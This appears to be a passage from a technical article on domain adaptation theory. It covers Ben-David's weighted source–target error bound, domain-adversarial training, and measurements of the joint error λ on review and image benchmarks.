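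The best learner in this setting follows from Bayes' rule. It starts from the prior, keeps the labelling rules that agree with the source labels, and updates their probabilities using all the observed inputs. For each target input it then chooses the label with the higher total probability. If ρ(y | x) is the updated probability of label y for input x, the learner's expected error is

1 − E_{x∼D_T} [ max_y ρ(y | x) ]

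One of the paper's examples shows how much the average target error can differ from the worst case. The source covers the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, the target covers the gap between −1 and 1, and the correct threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap. Its position in the gap cannot be determined from the source labels, so the best choice is 0, which has a target error of 0.5 in the worst case but 0.25 on average. If the source also covers the intervals from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, the average falls to about 0.06.

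A prior can also link the labelling rule to the target inputs. In another example, the source lies on a vertical line segment centred on the origin. The target lies on a parallel segment at an unknown height, and the correct boundary always runs from the origin through the target segment's midpoint. One labelled source example that is not at the origin shows which side of the boundary has the label 1, and the average height of the unlabelled target inputs estimates the midpoint. With 1,000 target inputs, the estimated boundary mislabels at most about 4.3% of the target, with 95% confidence. With unlimited data the error is zero. The prior takes the place of a small divergence here. Half the HΔH-divergence is 1, its maximum, so the classical bound rules out no target error even though λ is zero.

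The paper measures the remaining difficulty by U, the average entropy of the updated label probabilities. With two labels, U is 0 when the target labels are certain and 1 bit when both labels are equally likely everywhere. The paper proves that, in this two-label case, any learner's expected error is at least U²/4 + e², where e is the best learner's expected error. A learner can estimate U from its prior and sample, without target labels.

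The alternating points illustrate what the prior contributes. Suppose the learner believes that the target points all have the label 1 with probability 0.1 and all have the label 0 with probability 0.9. The best learner answers 0 on every target point and has an expected error of 0.1. The prior also implies that λ is 5/6 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9. Both targets produce the same source labels and unlabelled target inputs, so no amount of this data changes these probabilities. If the learner had started with 0.5 and 0.5, U would be 1 bit, and the expected error would be 1/2 whatever the learner did.

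## How much do a few labelled target examples help?

Suppose the new user has now marked 100 messages as spam or legitimate, and the provider still has 10,000 labelled messages from its existing users. The 100 messages come from the right domain, but there are few of them. Ben-David and colleagues studied learners that use both samples by minimising a weighted average of the two training errors:

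ε̂_α(h) = α ε̂_T(h) + (1 − α) ε̂_S(h)

The hats mark errors measured on the labelled samples. Setting α = 1 uses only the target sample, and setting it to 0 uses only the source sample. With m_T target and m_S source examples, each target example has weight α/m_T and each source example has weight (1 − α)/m_S. At α = 0.5, each of the new user's messages counts as much as 100 of the old ones. All messages count equally when α = m_T/(m_T + m_S), which is about 0.01 here.

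### The weighted bound

Theorem 3 of the 2010 paper bounds the target error of the classifier ĥ that minimises this weighted training error. Let h_T be the member of H with the lowest target error, and let m = m_S + m_T. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + 4 √( (α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S) · (2d ln(2(m + 1)) + 2 ln(8/δ)) ) + 2(1 − α) A

A = ½ d̂_HΔH(U_S, U_T) + 4 √( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(8/δ)) / m′ ) + λ

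The first term, ε_T(h_T), is the lowest target error that any member of H can achieve. The second term allows for sampling error in the labelled data. Its first factor is smallest when all examples have equal weight and grows as the weights become more uneven. For the provider, equal weighting gives the same precision as 10,100 examples from a single domain. That falls to the precision of about 396 examples at α = 0.5 and 100 at α = 1.

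The last term is the penalty for using a different domain. A is the sum of half the measured divergence, the allowance for finite unlabelled samples, and λ. Because the whole sum is multiplied by 1 − α, raising λ by 0.1 increases the bound as much as raising half the divergence by 0.1. Putting more weight on the target reduces the effect of both.

The proof uses the weighted error as a stepping stone. For any h in H, the true weighted error differs from the target error by

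(1 − α) |ε_S(h) − ε_T(h)| ≤ (1 − α) (½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ)

by the same triangle inequalities as before. The argument starts at the target error of ĥ and moves to its weighted error, then to its weighted training error. That is no larger than the weighted training error of h_T, because ĥ minimises it. Two more moves lead back to the target error of h_T. The argument thus crosses between target error and weighted error twice, which explains the factor of 2 in front of (1 − α)A.

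### When the bound says to ignore the source

To find the best α, Ben-David and colleagues drop constants and logarithms from the sampling term. Up to terms that do not depend on α, the bound becomes

f(α) = 2 √( d (α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S) ) + 2(1 − α) A

Start at α = 1 and move a small weight w to the source. The sampling term begins at 2√(d/m_T) and falls by about w times that amount, because the noise from the source sample enters only through w². The penalty rises by 2wA. The move therefore pays only if √(d/m_T) > A, which means

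m_T < d/A²

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2019) prove in *CrossTrainer* that f is convex in α, so if a small weight on the source does not lower f, a larger one does not either. With at least d/A² target examples, the best choice is α = 1, however many source examples are available.

For their product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues take d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which gives a threshold of 1,601/0.715² ≈ 3,130 target examples. This value of A leaves out λ. If λ is 0.2, A rises to 0.915 and the threshold falls to 1,601/0.915² ≈ 1,910.

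For a learner with 2,500 labelled target examples and a million source examples, the formula puts a weight of about 0.10 on the target and 0.90 on the source if λ = 0, but all the weight on the target if λ = 0.2. The learner can't determine which value of λ is right from the unlabelled data and the source labels.

The same mistake matters more for sources that look closer to the target. The table's distances from apparel reviews come from Blitzer and colleagues' 2007 conference version of the experiment.

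| Source reviews | Distance used for A | Threshold if λ = 0 | Threshold if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.780 | 2,630 | 1,670 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | 3,130 | 1,910 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | 8,010 | 3,820 |
| Kitchen | 0.336 | 14,180 | 5,570 |

For books the overlooked λ lowers the threshold by 37%, and for kitchen goods by 61%.

However, noisy labels can make λ large even when the two domains are identical. If λ is 0.2 for this reason alone, the threshold with d = 1,601 is about 40,000 target examples, and following the rule above that number means discarding useful source data. Ben-David and colleagues treat identical domains as the case A = 0, but A is 0 only if some classifier in H makes no errors.

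In their formula, whether a little source weight helps depends only on m_T. When m_T is below d/A², the best source weight is always positive, however small the source sample. Ten source examples beside 1,000 target examples, for instance, get a total weight of about 0.4%. They also describe a second cut-off, below which a small source sample should be ignored even when target examples are scarce, but the formula does not contain one.

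The figure of 3,130 also depends heavily on the simplifications. Restoring the theorem's constants and logarithms, with 2,500 source examples and δ = 0.05, raises the threshold to about 336,000. If A also includes its allowance for 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, the threshold drops to about 1,040. At the simplified threshold, the sampling term 2√(d/m_T) equals 2A, which is 1.43 for A = 0.715, so both bounds compared by the rule exceed 1.

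### The experiment with product reviews

Ben-David and colleagues tested the trade-off on their Amazon reviews, which covered apparel, books, DVDs, electronics, and kitchen and housewares. Reviews with one or two stars counted as negative and those with four or five as positive, and they discarded the rest. Each product type had 1,600 labelled reviews. Apparel was always the target. They trained linear classifiers for a range of values of α, and compared the test error with this approximation to the bound:

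√( 1,601 · (α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S) ) + (1 − α) ζ

Here ζ is the distance estimated by a domain classifier, which replaces A. They ignored λ as negligible, reasoning that there is probably one good classifier for all product types, which gives positive words high positive weights and negative words high negative weights. They did not report a measured value of λ.

They varied one quantity at a time. Blitzer and colleagues, who drew on eight product types, give the settings for the 2007 plots:

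- The source was books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods, with 2,500 source and 1,000 target reviews.
- The number of target reviews was 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000, with 2,500 DVD reviews as the source.
- The number of DVD reviews was 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,500, with 2,500 target reviews.

(The 2010 description has only 1,600 labelled reviews per type, so these settings cannot all apply to it.)

In both papers, the test-error curves were roughly convex in α, like the approximation. More distant sources gave higher target error. More target reviews lowered the error and moved the best α towards 1. In every case, the α that minimised the approximation also gave a low test error. With enough target reviews, it was best to use them alone, however many source reviews were available.

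The last result only roughly matches the predicted cut-off. The 2007 plots show it at 2,500 target reviews, below the computed threshold of 3,130. With 2,500 target reviews, the formula still gives 2,500 DVD reviews a weight of about 0.09. An overlooked λ of 0.085 would lower the threshold to 2,500, but so would a modest change in the constants, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

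The scale of the distance is also uncertain. The 2007 paper computes ζ as 1 minus the domain classifier's hinge loss, a penalty on its scores, so a value of 1 means the domains are perfectly separable. The 2010 paper describes ζ as an estimate of d_H, which runs from 0 to 2, and only half of d_H belongs in A. If 0.715 is on the 0-to-2 scale, A is about 0.36 and the threshold is about 12,500.

Ben-David and colleagues say the plotted curves are not numerical estimates of the true error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone is well above ½. The experiment supports the shape of the trade-off for one task with one target domain, but it gives no numerical guarantee and does not confirm the threshold of 3,130.

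### Later tests of the weighting

*CrossTrainer* trains on the same weighted error but chooses α by cross-validation on the labelled target data. Chen and colleagues did not use the formula for α because good estimates of A are computationally intractable, and because the formula minimises a bound instead of the error itself. They tested the method on eight datasets against five other adaptation methods and against training on the target data, the source data or their unweighted union. Its accuracy was the best, or within 0.1 points of the best, in 15 of 18 settings.

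Their Amazon results show how much a few hundred target labels can help when added to 2,000 source reviews. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Source → target | Target labels | Target only | Source only | Union | Tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books → electronics | 500 | 79.2 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| Books → electronics | 1,000 | 82.4 | 70.8 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Electronics → kitchen | 500 | 80.9 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
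| Electronics → kitchen | 1,000 | 85.7 | 84.4 | 88.6 | 89.5 |

For kitchen goods, 1,000 target labels raised accuracy from 84.4% to 89.5%. Most of the gain came from the labels themselves, since combining the source and target data without weighting already gave 88.6%. With 500 electronics labels, adding the book reviews did not improve accuracy.

These figures also suggest that a λ of 0.2 is plausible for reviews. The best kitchen classifier misclassified 10.5% of the target reviews, and a similar error on the source would bring the two errors' sum to about 0.2. More training data might produce a better joint classifier.

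Across the datasets, accuracy usually rose to a single peak as α increased and then fell, but the curves did not always have the regular curvature seen in 2010. A single peak is enough for a search that needs far fewer training runs than trying 100 values of α. So the tests support weighting the two errors but do not test the threshold.

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, come closer to testing it by searching over α for three pairs of image-classification tasks. The best α was often very close to 1 but never exactly 1, so the source always helped at least slightly, even when it was very different from the target.

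They also evaluated the bound, including λ, on an artificial problem with known distributions. The input is a single number, and the two target classes follow normal distributions centred at −5 and 5 with standard deviation 10. The source distributions have the same shape but are shifted slightly to the right. As source examples are added without weighting, the true target error can first fall and then rise. The bound was far too high to be informative and did not show this pattern. Their formula gives a λ of 0.618 for a shift of 1.6 and 0.617 for no shift, so nearly all of λ comes from the overlap between the classes rather than the difference between the domains.

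### Why other analyses find no cut-off

The cut-off at d/A² exists because the penalty in the bound is proportional to the source weight. In many statistical models, a small source weight w moves the fitted parameters by an amount proportional to w, and the resulting error grows with w². The reduction in sampling error is still proportional to w, so in these models a small enough source weight always lowers the total error.

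Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, analyse how to weight target and source data when estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. The target samples come from that distribution and the source samples from a second Gaussian. With the best weighting, the squared error is lower than with target data alone, however far apart the two means are. If target data alone gives a squared error of 1 and source data is unlimited, the best weighting halves the error when the squared distance between the means is 1, but reduces it only to 0.9 when the squared distance is 9. They say that the 2010 bounds do not show the full advantage of weighting. In their tests on film reviews from IMDB, adding weighted reviews from Rotten Tomatoes gave lower error than training on either set alone.

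Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, reach a similar result for general parametric models, assuming that the source and target parameters are close. If a target example has weight 1, the best weight for each source example is 1/(1 + t·m_S), where t measures the squared distance between the parameters. This weight is never zero. Substituting it into their error formula shows that the whole source sample is worth

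1 / (1/m_S + t)

target examples. If t is 0.001, then 1,000 source examples are worth 500 target examples, and a million are worth about 999. The value of the source has a ceiling of 1/t, but there is no point at which the learner should throw it away.

These models use squared error or log loss, while the 2010 theorem concerns classification error and covers every pair of domains. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) finds the same kind of ceiling for classification error in a family of problems where the source boundary is tilted from the target boundary. Up to constant factors, the source is worth s²/(1/m_S + τ²) target examples, where s is the strength of the source signal in the target's direction and τ limits the tilt. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor over the whole family.

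The tilt raises the same difficulty as λ. Even a learner that knows the source distribution exactly cannot tell which of several target boundaries goes with it. But Chen and Feng show that the learner doesn't need to know s or τ. Their procedure uses some target labels to propose a classifier trained on both samples, then checks it on separate target labels before accepting it. For a fixed number of features, the procedure's error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. If the source is useless or misleading, the procedure still does as well as target data alone, up to the same factor.

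Weighting cannot extract all the information in a source. Blitzer and colleagues mention a source whose labels are the reverse of the target's. If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, every classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ is 1. A few target labels would reveal the reversal, and flipping the source labels would then make them all usable. Chen and Feng prove that, in a family of such problems with at most half as many target as source examples, a standard classifier trained on the original labels with any non-negative weights can have exponentially higher worst-case error than the best method.

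## Does the joint error stay small when a network learns its own features?

The classifiers in the previous sections took their inputs as given, but a neural network transforms its inputs first. Its feature map g turns each input x into a representation g(x), and a classifier h from H labels that representation. For a fixed g, the theorem applies to the combined classifiers h∘g, which give x the label h(g(x)):

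ε_T(h∘g) ≤ ε_S(h∘g) + ½ d_HΔH(g(D_S), g(D_T)) + λ(g)

λ(g) = min_{h ∈ H} [ ε_S(h∘g) + ε_T(h∘g) ]

Here g(D_S) and g(D_T) are the distributions of the representations in the two domains. The old proof still works because h∘g and h′∘g disagree on x exactly when h and h′ disagree on g(x). All three terms now depend on g, so the joint error λ(g) can change when training changes the features.

Learned features can lower λ. In the earlier example of molecules that have a property when they contain exactly one of two functional groups, linear classifiers on the two raw features had a λ of 0.5. If g adds a feature for "exactly one group present", a linear classifier makes no errors, so λ(g) is 0.

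But g can also map inputs with different labels to the same representation, and then no classifier that uses only g(x) can label them all correctly. If H contains every function, λ(g) is never below the λ of the original inputs, because every function of g(x) is also a function of x.

The joint error stays constant if we treat the whole network as the hypothesis and let the class contain every combination of a classifier from H and a feature map from some set G. *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2019) compares this version of the bound with the one that uses λ(g), the joint error for a given feature map g. The joint error of the whole class is the smallest λ(g) that any g in G achieves, so it is never larger than λ(g) for the features in use. But the divergence then covers all pairs of networks in the class, so training one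 network cannot reduce it. Methods that try to bring the domains together therefore rely on the version with λ(g).

### Training features against a domain classifier

The best known of these methods is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, which Ganin and colleagues described in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It has three parts: the feature map g, a label classifier h, and a domain classifier that tries to tell source features from target features. Each round of training does the following:

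1. Compute g(x) for a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs.
2. Adjust h and g to reduce the label classifier's loss on the source labels.
3. Adjust the domain classifier to separate the two sets of features better.
4. Adjust g in the opposite direction, so that the domain classifier does worse.

If the domain classifier ends up guessing, its estimate of the divergence is zero. The features then count as domain-invariant, though as an earlier section explained, this estimate can be too low. In effect, g and h minimise

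source loss + α · (estimated divergence between g(D_S) and g(D_T))

where α is a weight that the user chooses. These two quantities stand in for the first two terms of the bound. λ(g) is missing because computing it would take target labels. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, trace many adaptation methods to this reading of the theorem.

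The source loss rules out the most obvious failure, a constant g that maps every input to the same point. This g makes the divergence zero for any two domains, but then h cannot do well on the source either.

What remains depends on λ(g). Together, the bound and the lower limit from the section on the joint error give, for every h,

λ(g) − ε_S(h∘g) ≤ ε_T(h∘g) ≤ λ(g) + ε_S(h∘g) + ½ d_HΔH(g(D_S), g(D_T))

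Suppose training brings the source error down to 0.01 and half the divergence to 0.02. The target error then lies between λ(g) − 0.01 and λ(g) + 0.03. This range narrows as training reduces both quantities further, and if both reach zero, the target error is exactly λ(g), the one term in the bound that the training objective omits.

### A map that aligns the domains and reverses the labels

Zhao and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that λ(g) can be as large as 1 in this situation. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere labels every input in both domains correctly, so λ is 0 for the class of classifiers that output 1 on a single interval.

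Now let g add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so every measure of distance between them is zero. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half of the interval in the source and to the lower half in the target. Whatever label a classifier gives to a point, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, and so for every h

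ε_S(h∘g) + ε_T(h∘g) = 1

The joint error has risen from 0 to 1, and any reduction in source error now raises target error by the same amount. A classifier that guesses at random has an error of 0.5 in each domain, while one with a source error of 0.02 has a target error of 0.98.

A small change to g gives the opposite outcome. Suppose g treats source inputs as before but sends each target input x to 2 − x. The target inputs again become uniform between 0 and 1, but in reverse order, so the label 1 belongs to the upper half in both domains. The table compares the three representations for interval classifiers.

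| Representation | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Target error of a classifier with no source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 0.5 |
| Target shifted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target shifted and reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original inputs, an interval with no source error must begin at −1/2 and end at 0 or later. Its target error is 0 if it ends at 3/2, and reaches a maximum of 0.5 if it ends before 1 or after 2. Aligning the inputs with the first map therefore does more harm than leaving them unchanged could have done.

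The two maps produce the same source features with the same labels, and the same distribution of target features. The training objective is zero for both. Nothing in the learner's data favours either map, so which one the network learns depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the path of its training.

The last two terms of the bound sum to 1 in the first two rows. Changing g only moves the missing information about the target labels from one term to the other, as changing H did with the alternating points. The first map moves all of it from the divergence, which the learner can estimate, to λ(g). The learner can then no longer detect the risk of a large target error from the divergence, although alignment has not removed that risk.

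### Domains with different shares of each class

Real feature maps might be expected to avoid such a reversal. But a simpler difference between the domains is enough to force λ(g) up. Let p_S and p_T be the shares of source and target inputs whose correct label is 1. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any h outputs 1 equally often in both. It must then miss p_S or p_T or both, and each miss costs at least as much error as its size. If the features are only partly aligned, the two rates at which h outputs 1 can differ by up to half the H-divergence. Together this gives

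½ d_H(g(D_S), g(D_T)) + λ(g) ≥ |p_S − p_T|

Suppose spam makes up 20% of the existing users' mail and 60% of the new user's. Then λ(g) is at least 0.4 for every g that aligns the features perfectly, so a filter with a source error of 2% on those features misclassifies at least 38% of the new user's mail. Zhao and colleagues prove an information-theoretic lower bound on the sum of the two errors. Their bound is half the square of the amount by which the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions exceeds that between the feature distributions, or about 0.06 in this example.

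Aligning the features can still leave a large joint error when both domains have the same share of each label. In the one-dimensional example, half of each domain has the label 1, so both limits are zero, but λ(g) is 1.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to recognise digits, using two collections of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS) and one of house numbers from street photographs (SVHN). The ten digits occur in different proportions in these collections. On each of four source–target pairs, target accuracy rose steeply for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. A growing λ(g) would produce this pattern, but ordinary overfitting to the source might too. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because it shows the unadapted network's target accuracy only as a single level, not over the course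 of training.

### How much freedom the feature map has

In the example with the two maps, the harmful map and the harmless one did equally well on the training objective. Chuang and colleagues describe a case in which a harmful map does better than a harmless one. Their inputs lie in a plane, and g reduces each input to a single number. The domains do not overlap, and the share of label 1 differs slightly between them.

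Suppose the share of ones is 51% in the source and 49% in the target. A linear g that keeps the classes in their places leaves a difference of 0.02 between the two feature distributions, so the objective is 0.02 when α is 1. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear g can place the target's 51% of zeros exactly where the source has its 51% of ones, which brings the objective to 0 and the target error to 1. A learner that searches flexible maps thoroughly enough will therefore choose this map, which gets every target label wrong, over the harmless linear one to lower the objective by 0.02.

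Chuang and colleagues tested the effect of flexibility by training DANN on book reviews and applying it to reviews of kitchen goods. With the label classifier fixed at four layers, target error first fell and then rose as they added layers to g. When they instead fixed the total at eight layers and varied the layer at which they aligned the domains, target error was lowest at one particular layer. The depth of the label classifier had much less effect on target error. The rise in target error with a deeper g is only indirect evidence about the joint error, because they did not measure λ(g) and very deep networks of this simple kind can be harder to train for other reasons.

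They also derive a bound that makes this freedom explicit. It uses the given g in the joint term only on the source, and adds a term for the variety of feature maps in G:

sup_{h ∈ H; g, g′ ∈ G} | Pr_S[h(g(x)) ≠ h(g′(x))] − Pr_T[h(g(x)) ≠ h(g′(x))] |

The term does not depend on target labels. It equals 1 for the two maps in the previous example, because a classifier that outputs 1 for values above 1/2 gives each source input the same label under both maps and each target input opposite labels. Restricting G makes the term smaller, but may leave no map that aligns the domains well or has a low joint error.

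### Two classifiers that change places

An experimenter who holds the target labels can compute what the learner cannot. Zhong, Fang and colleagues, in *How does the Combined Risk Affect the Performance of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, relate λ(g) to an exchange of classifiers. As before, h_S and h_T are the classifiers in H with the lowest source error and the lowest target error, here on the features g. Let δ be the sum of their errors at home, ε_S(h_S∘g) + ε_T(h_T∘g). Then

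2λ(g) − δ ≤ ε_S(h_T∘g) + ε_T(h_S∘g) ≤ 2λ(g) + d_HΔH(g(D_S), g(D_T)) + δ

The middle expression is the target error of h_S plus the source error of h_T. The left inequality holds because the source and target errors of h_S sum to at least λ(g), and so do those of h_T. The right inequality comes from applying the bound once from source to target and once from target to source. Each application adds λ(g) and half the divergence.

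The printed theorem includes only half the divergence on the right-hand side, which makes the bound too small. Suppose H contains three classifiers. The first errs on 1% of each domain, the second is always right on the source and always wrong on the target, and the third is always wrong on the source and always right on the target. Then λ(g) is 0.02, δ is 0 and half the divergence is 0.98. The exchanged errors sum to 2, which exceeds the printed limit of 0.04 + 0.98 = 1.02. With the whole divergence, the limit is 0.04 + 1.96 = 2.

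When the features are aligned and each domain is easy to classify on its own, the divergence and δ are both near zero, and λ(g) is close to half the exchanged error. In the one-dimensional example, each domain's classifier is wrong everywhere in the other domain, so the exchanged error is 2 and λ(g) is 1. Zhong and colleagues treat the exchanged error as a measure of how much the rules linking features to labels differ between the domains.

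### Measurements with the target labels in hand

Zhong and colleagues tracked the joint error, λ(g), during training on Image-CLEF, a benchmark of the 12 object classes shared by three public image collections. They used Caltech-256 as the source and Pascal VOC 2012 as the target. When training controlled only the source error and the divergence, or added only a few confident guesses at target labels, the joint error could rise, and accuracy fell as it rose. They published the values as a graph and did not state how they approximated h*.

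For this pair, the same paper reports a final target accuracy of 65.5% for ResNet-50, an image network, without adaptation and 74.3% for DANN. So alignment can bring a net gain even where the joint error tends to grow.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) describe their method more clearly in *Transferable Adversarial Training*. They used VisDA-2017, where the source is computer renderings of objects and the target is real photographs, again in 12 classes. They took features from three networks: ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs; DANN; and Maximum Classifier Discrepancy, another adversarial method. They trained a new classifier on each set of features, using labels from both domains, and added its source and target errors to estimate λ(g). The sum was substantially higher for both adversarial methods than for ResNet-50. These values, too, appear only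 in a graph.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment. ImageNet consists of photographs, like the target, so the pre-trained features come largely from labelled images similar to the target's. Training on renderings could make those features less useful for photographs even without a domain classifier. The right baseline would be a network trained further on the source labels without alignment, but the paper does not state whether its ResNet-50 had this training.

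Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) found a similar loss in *Transferability vs. Discriminability* and proposed a mechanism. They decomposed the features into independent directions and used singular values to measure how strongly the features vary along each. The directions with the largest singular values dominated transfer between the domains. Adversarial training favoured these directions at the expense of weaker ones, which carried much of the structure that separates the classes.

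*Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier test in which a linear classifier was trained on the labels of both domains. The classifier's average error over the two domains estimates half the joint error, and it was much higher on DANN's features than on those of the pre-trained ResNet-50. Park and colleagues repeated the test to compare DANN with their own method, which guesses target labels and pulls features of the same class together, and found that the joint error was significantly lower for their features. The two methods differ in several ways, including the equalising of class sizes in Park and colleagues' method, so this result does not show what alignment alone does to λ(g).

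A higher joint error did not mean lower target accuracy in these experiments. On VisDA-2017, Park and colleagues list an average accuracy of 49.4% for an unadapted ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, against 57.4% for DANN and 71.9% for Maximum Classifier Discrepancy. The joint error concerns the best classifier that could be found with all the labels, and a classifier trained only on renderings starts far from that one. Alignment can bring the trained classifier closer to the best one even while making the best one worse.

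The averages also hide large losses on some classes. Under DANN, accuracy on cars fell from 91.7% to 44.3%, and on trucks from 25.9% to 7.8%. Features that confuse some classes across the domains would produce such losses, though these figures alone do not establish the cause.

### Leaving the features alone

Liu and colleagues concluded from their measurement that adaptation should leave g fixed. Their method moves the feature vectors of both domains, each in about ten small steps. The steps reduce the domain classifier's accuracy and, for source vectors, the label classifier's accuracy too, while a penalty keeps each vector near its starting point. They then train the label classifier to predict the original labels of the moved source vectors, and to give each moved target vector the same prediction as the original vector.

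Because g does not change, neither does λ(g). Liu and colleagues call this guaranteed adaptability. It means that training will not raise the joint error, but the error may already be large at the start. If the pre-trained features merge two classes across the domains, they will still do so after training.

### Errors on training data and on new data

Whether λ is usually small is the question that Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, took up on a larger scale. Across all their experiments they trained more than 12,000 models on five groups of datasets, which covered digits, photographs and drawings of objects, product reviews, and the links between sentences in a text. They distinguish two quantities. One is λ itself, a property of the two distributions. The other is its counterpart on the samples,

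λ̃ = min_{h ∈ H} [ error of h on the source sample + error of h on the target sample ]

To estimate either λ or λ̃, they trained a classifier on the labelled samples from both domains. The sum of its errors on those samples is an upper limit on λ̃. For λ, they needed data the classifier had not seen, plus an allowance for chance.

The estimated limits on λ̃ were mostly close to zero, but those on λ varied widely, and a notable share were large. Sicilia and colleagues consider the λ̃ result more informative and conclude that adaptability is very often good.

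That conclusion holds for the samples but not for λ. A linear classifier with 1,600 features can usually fit any labels on 1,000 inputs, as noted in the section on the divergence. With 500 examples from each domain, λ̃ would then be zero even if the target labels were random. On new target inputs, every classifier would be wrong half the time, so λ would be at least 0.5.

Their bound, which contains λ̃ in place of λ, remains valid in such a case. But it also contains the divergence between the samples, and the flexibility that brings λ̃ to zero also raises half of that divergence to 1, because a class this flexible includes two classifiers that agree on every source example and disagree on every target example. A λ̃ near zero therefore gives a useful bound only if the sample divergence for the same class is also small.

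Some of the spread in the other estimates comes from the margin added for sampling error. With 1,000 unseen examples from each domain, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.09 to the sum of the two errors at 95% confidence. With 100 from each, it adds about 0.27, which is enough to make a joint error of zero look large.

Sicilia and colleagues also measured λ̃ on features that DANN had learned from digit images. They chose digits because the class proportions differ between the digit datasets. They trained networks whose weights follow a probability distribution, and recorded how far training moved this distribution from its starting point. They call this distance the solution's sample complexity, because a larger distance means more data is needed for the same guarantee.

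Networks that had moved further from their starting point tended to have a smaller λ̃. But DANN's advantage in divergence over an unadapted network also shrank as the distance grew. A user can keep the network close to its starting point and get better alignment, or let it move and get a smaller joint error on the samples. Sicilia and colleagues suggest using large amounts of unlabelled data when the network is allowed to move.

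This need not conflict with Chuang and colleagues' finding that more freedom for g eventually raises the target error, because the two studies measured different things. A network that is free to change its features can fit the samples of both domains more closely, which lowers λ̃ whether or not λ also falls.

### How far the measurements can be wrong

All these estimates replace the ideal joint hypothesis with a trained classifier. As an earlier section explained, this can only overestimate λ(g) when the error is measured on the full distributions, but the estimate may be too low when the error is measured on the classifier's own training data. Averaged over samples, λ̃ is at most λ, because h* is among the candidates and its expected error on the samples is λ.

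The reported increases are therefore differences between upper limits on λ(g), and an upper limit can rise even if λ(g) stays the same. This could have happened with DANN. Liu and colleagues found that the singular values of DANN's weight matrices varied more than those of ResNet-50, with some very large ones, and interpreted this as a sign of distorted features. Such features can also slow down the usual training algorithms. If the classifier trained on DANN's features stopped short of its optimum, λ(g) would look larger than it is.

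The choice of H also affects the result. Park and colleagues used a linear classifier, and Chen and colleagues report that they did too. A feature map can bend the boundary between two classes without mixing them, which raises λ(g) for linear classifiers even though more flexible classifiers would still separate the classes. This rise matters if the network's final layer is linear, as it often is, but it is a different problem from the irreversible mixing in Zhao and colleagues' example.

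Benchmarks probably make the joint error look smaller than it is in general. The three parts of Image-CLEF have the same 12 classes because its makers chose classes that the collections shared, and VisDA-2017 pairs renderings and photographs of the same kinds of object. In both cases people expected transfer to work. An email provider doesn't choose new users this way, so a new user's proportion of spam may differ from that of existing users, and so may their standard for what counts as spam.

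The networks in these studies are also small by the standards of 2026. The measurements date from 2019 to 2022 and use features from networks such as ResNet-50 and BERT, an early language model, or from networks with a few layers. A single classifier may do well in both domains when it uses features from larger models trained on more varied data, but these studies don't show whether it does. Applying Liu and colleagues' test to a frozen model would only require training a new classifier on the model's features, using labelled examples from both domains.

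## Can the joint error be replaced by a quantity that is easier to know?

Researchers have proposed several bounds and estimates that replace λ with another quantity. Some of these quantities do not depend on the hypothesis class, and others need only unlabelled target data. The twelve alternating points are a useful test for all of them. The classifier that always predicts 0 makes no source errors there, and half the divergence is 1/6. Its target error is 1 if the target points have label 1 and 0 if they have label 0, and a learner without target labels cannot distinguish these two cases.

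### The distance between the labelling functions

Zhao and colleagues objected that λ is usually intractable to compute, and that it can make the bound loose because it contains errors from both domains. They proposed a bound without it. For classifiers that output 0 or 1, and with the factor 2 kept in the divergence, their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_{D_S}|f_S − f_T|, E_{D_T}|f_S − f_T| }

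The last term is the average gap between the two labelling functions. Ben-David and colleagues had used the same term, together with total variation, in their simpler theorem. The term does not depend on H and is zero under covariate shift. Zhao and colleagues conclude that, in this case, matching the input distributions and reaching a small source error are enough for a small target error.

The alternating points are a counterexample to this conclusion. If the target points have the label 1, a single rule labels both domains, so the last term is zero. For the classifier that always predicts 0, the three terms add up to 0 + 1/6 + 0 = 1/6, but its target error is 1.

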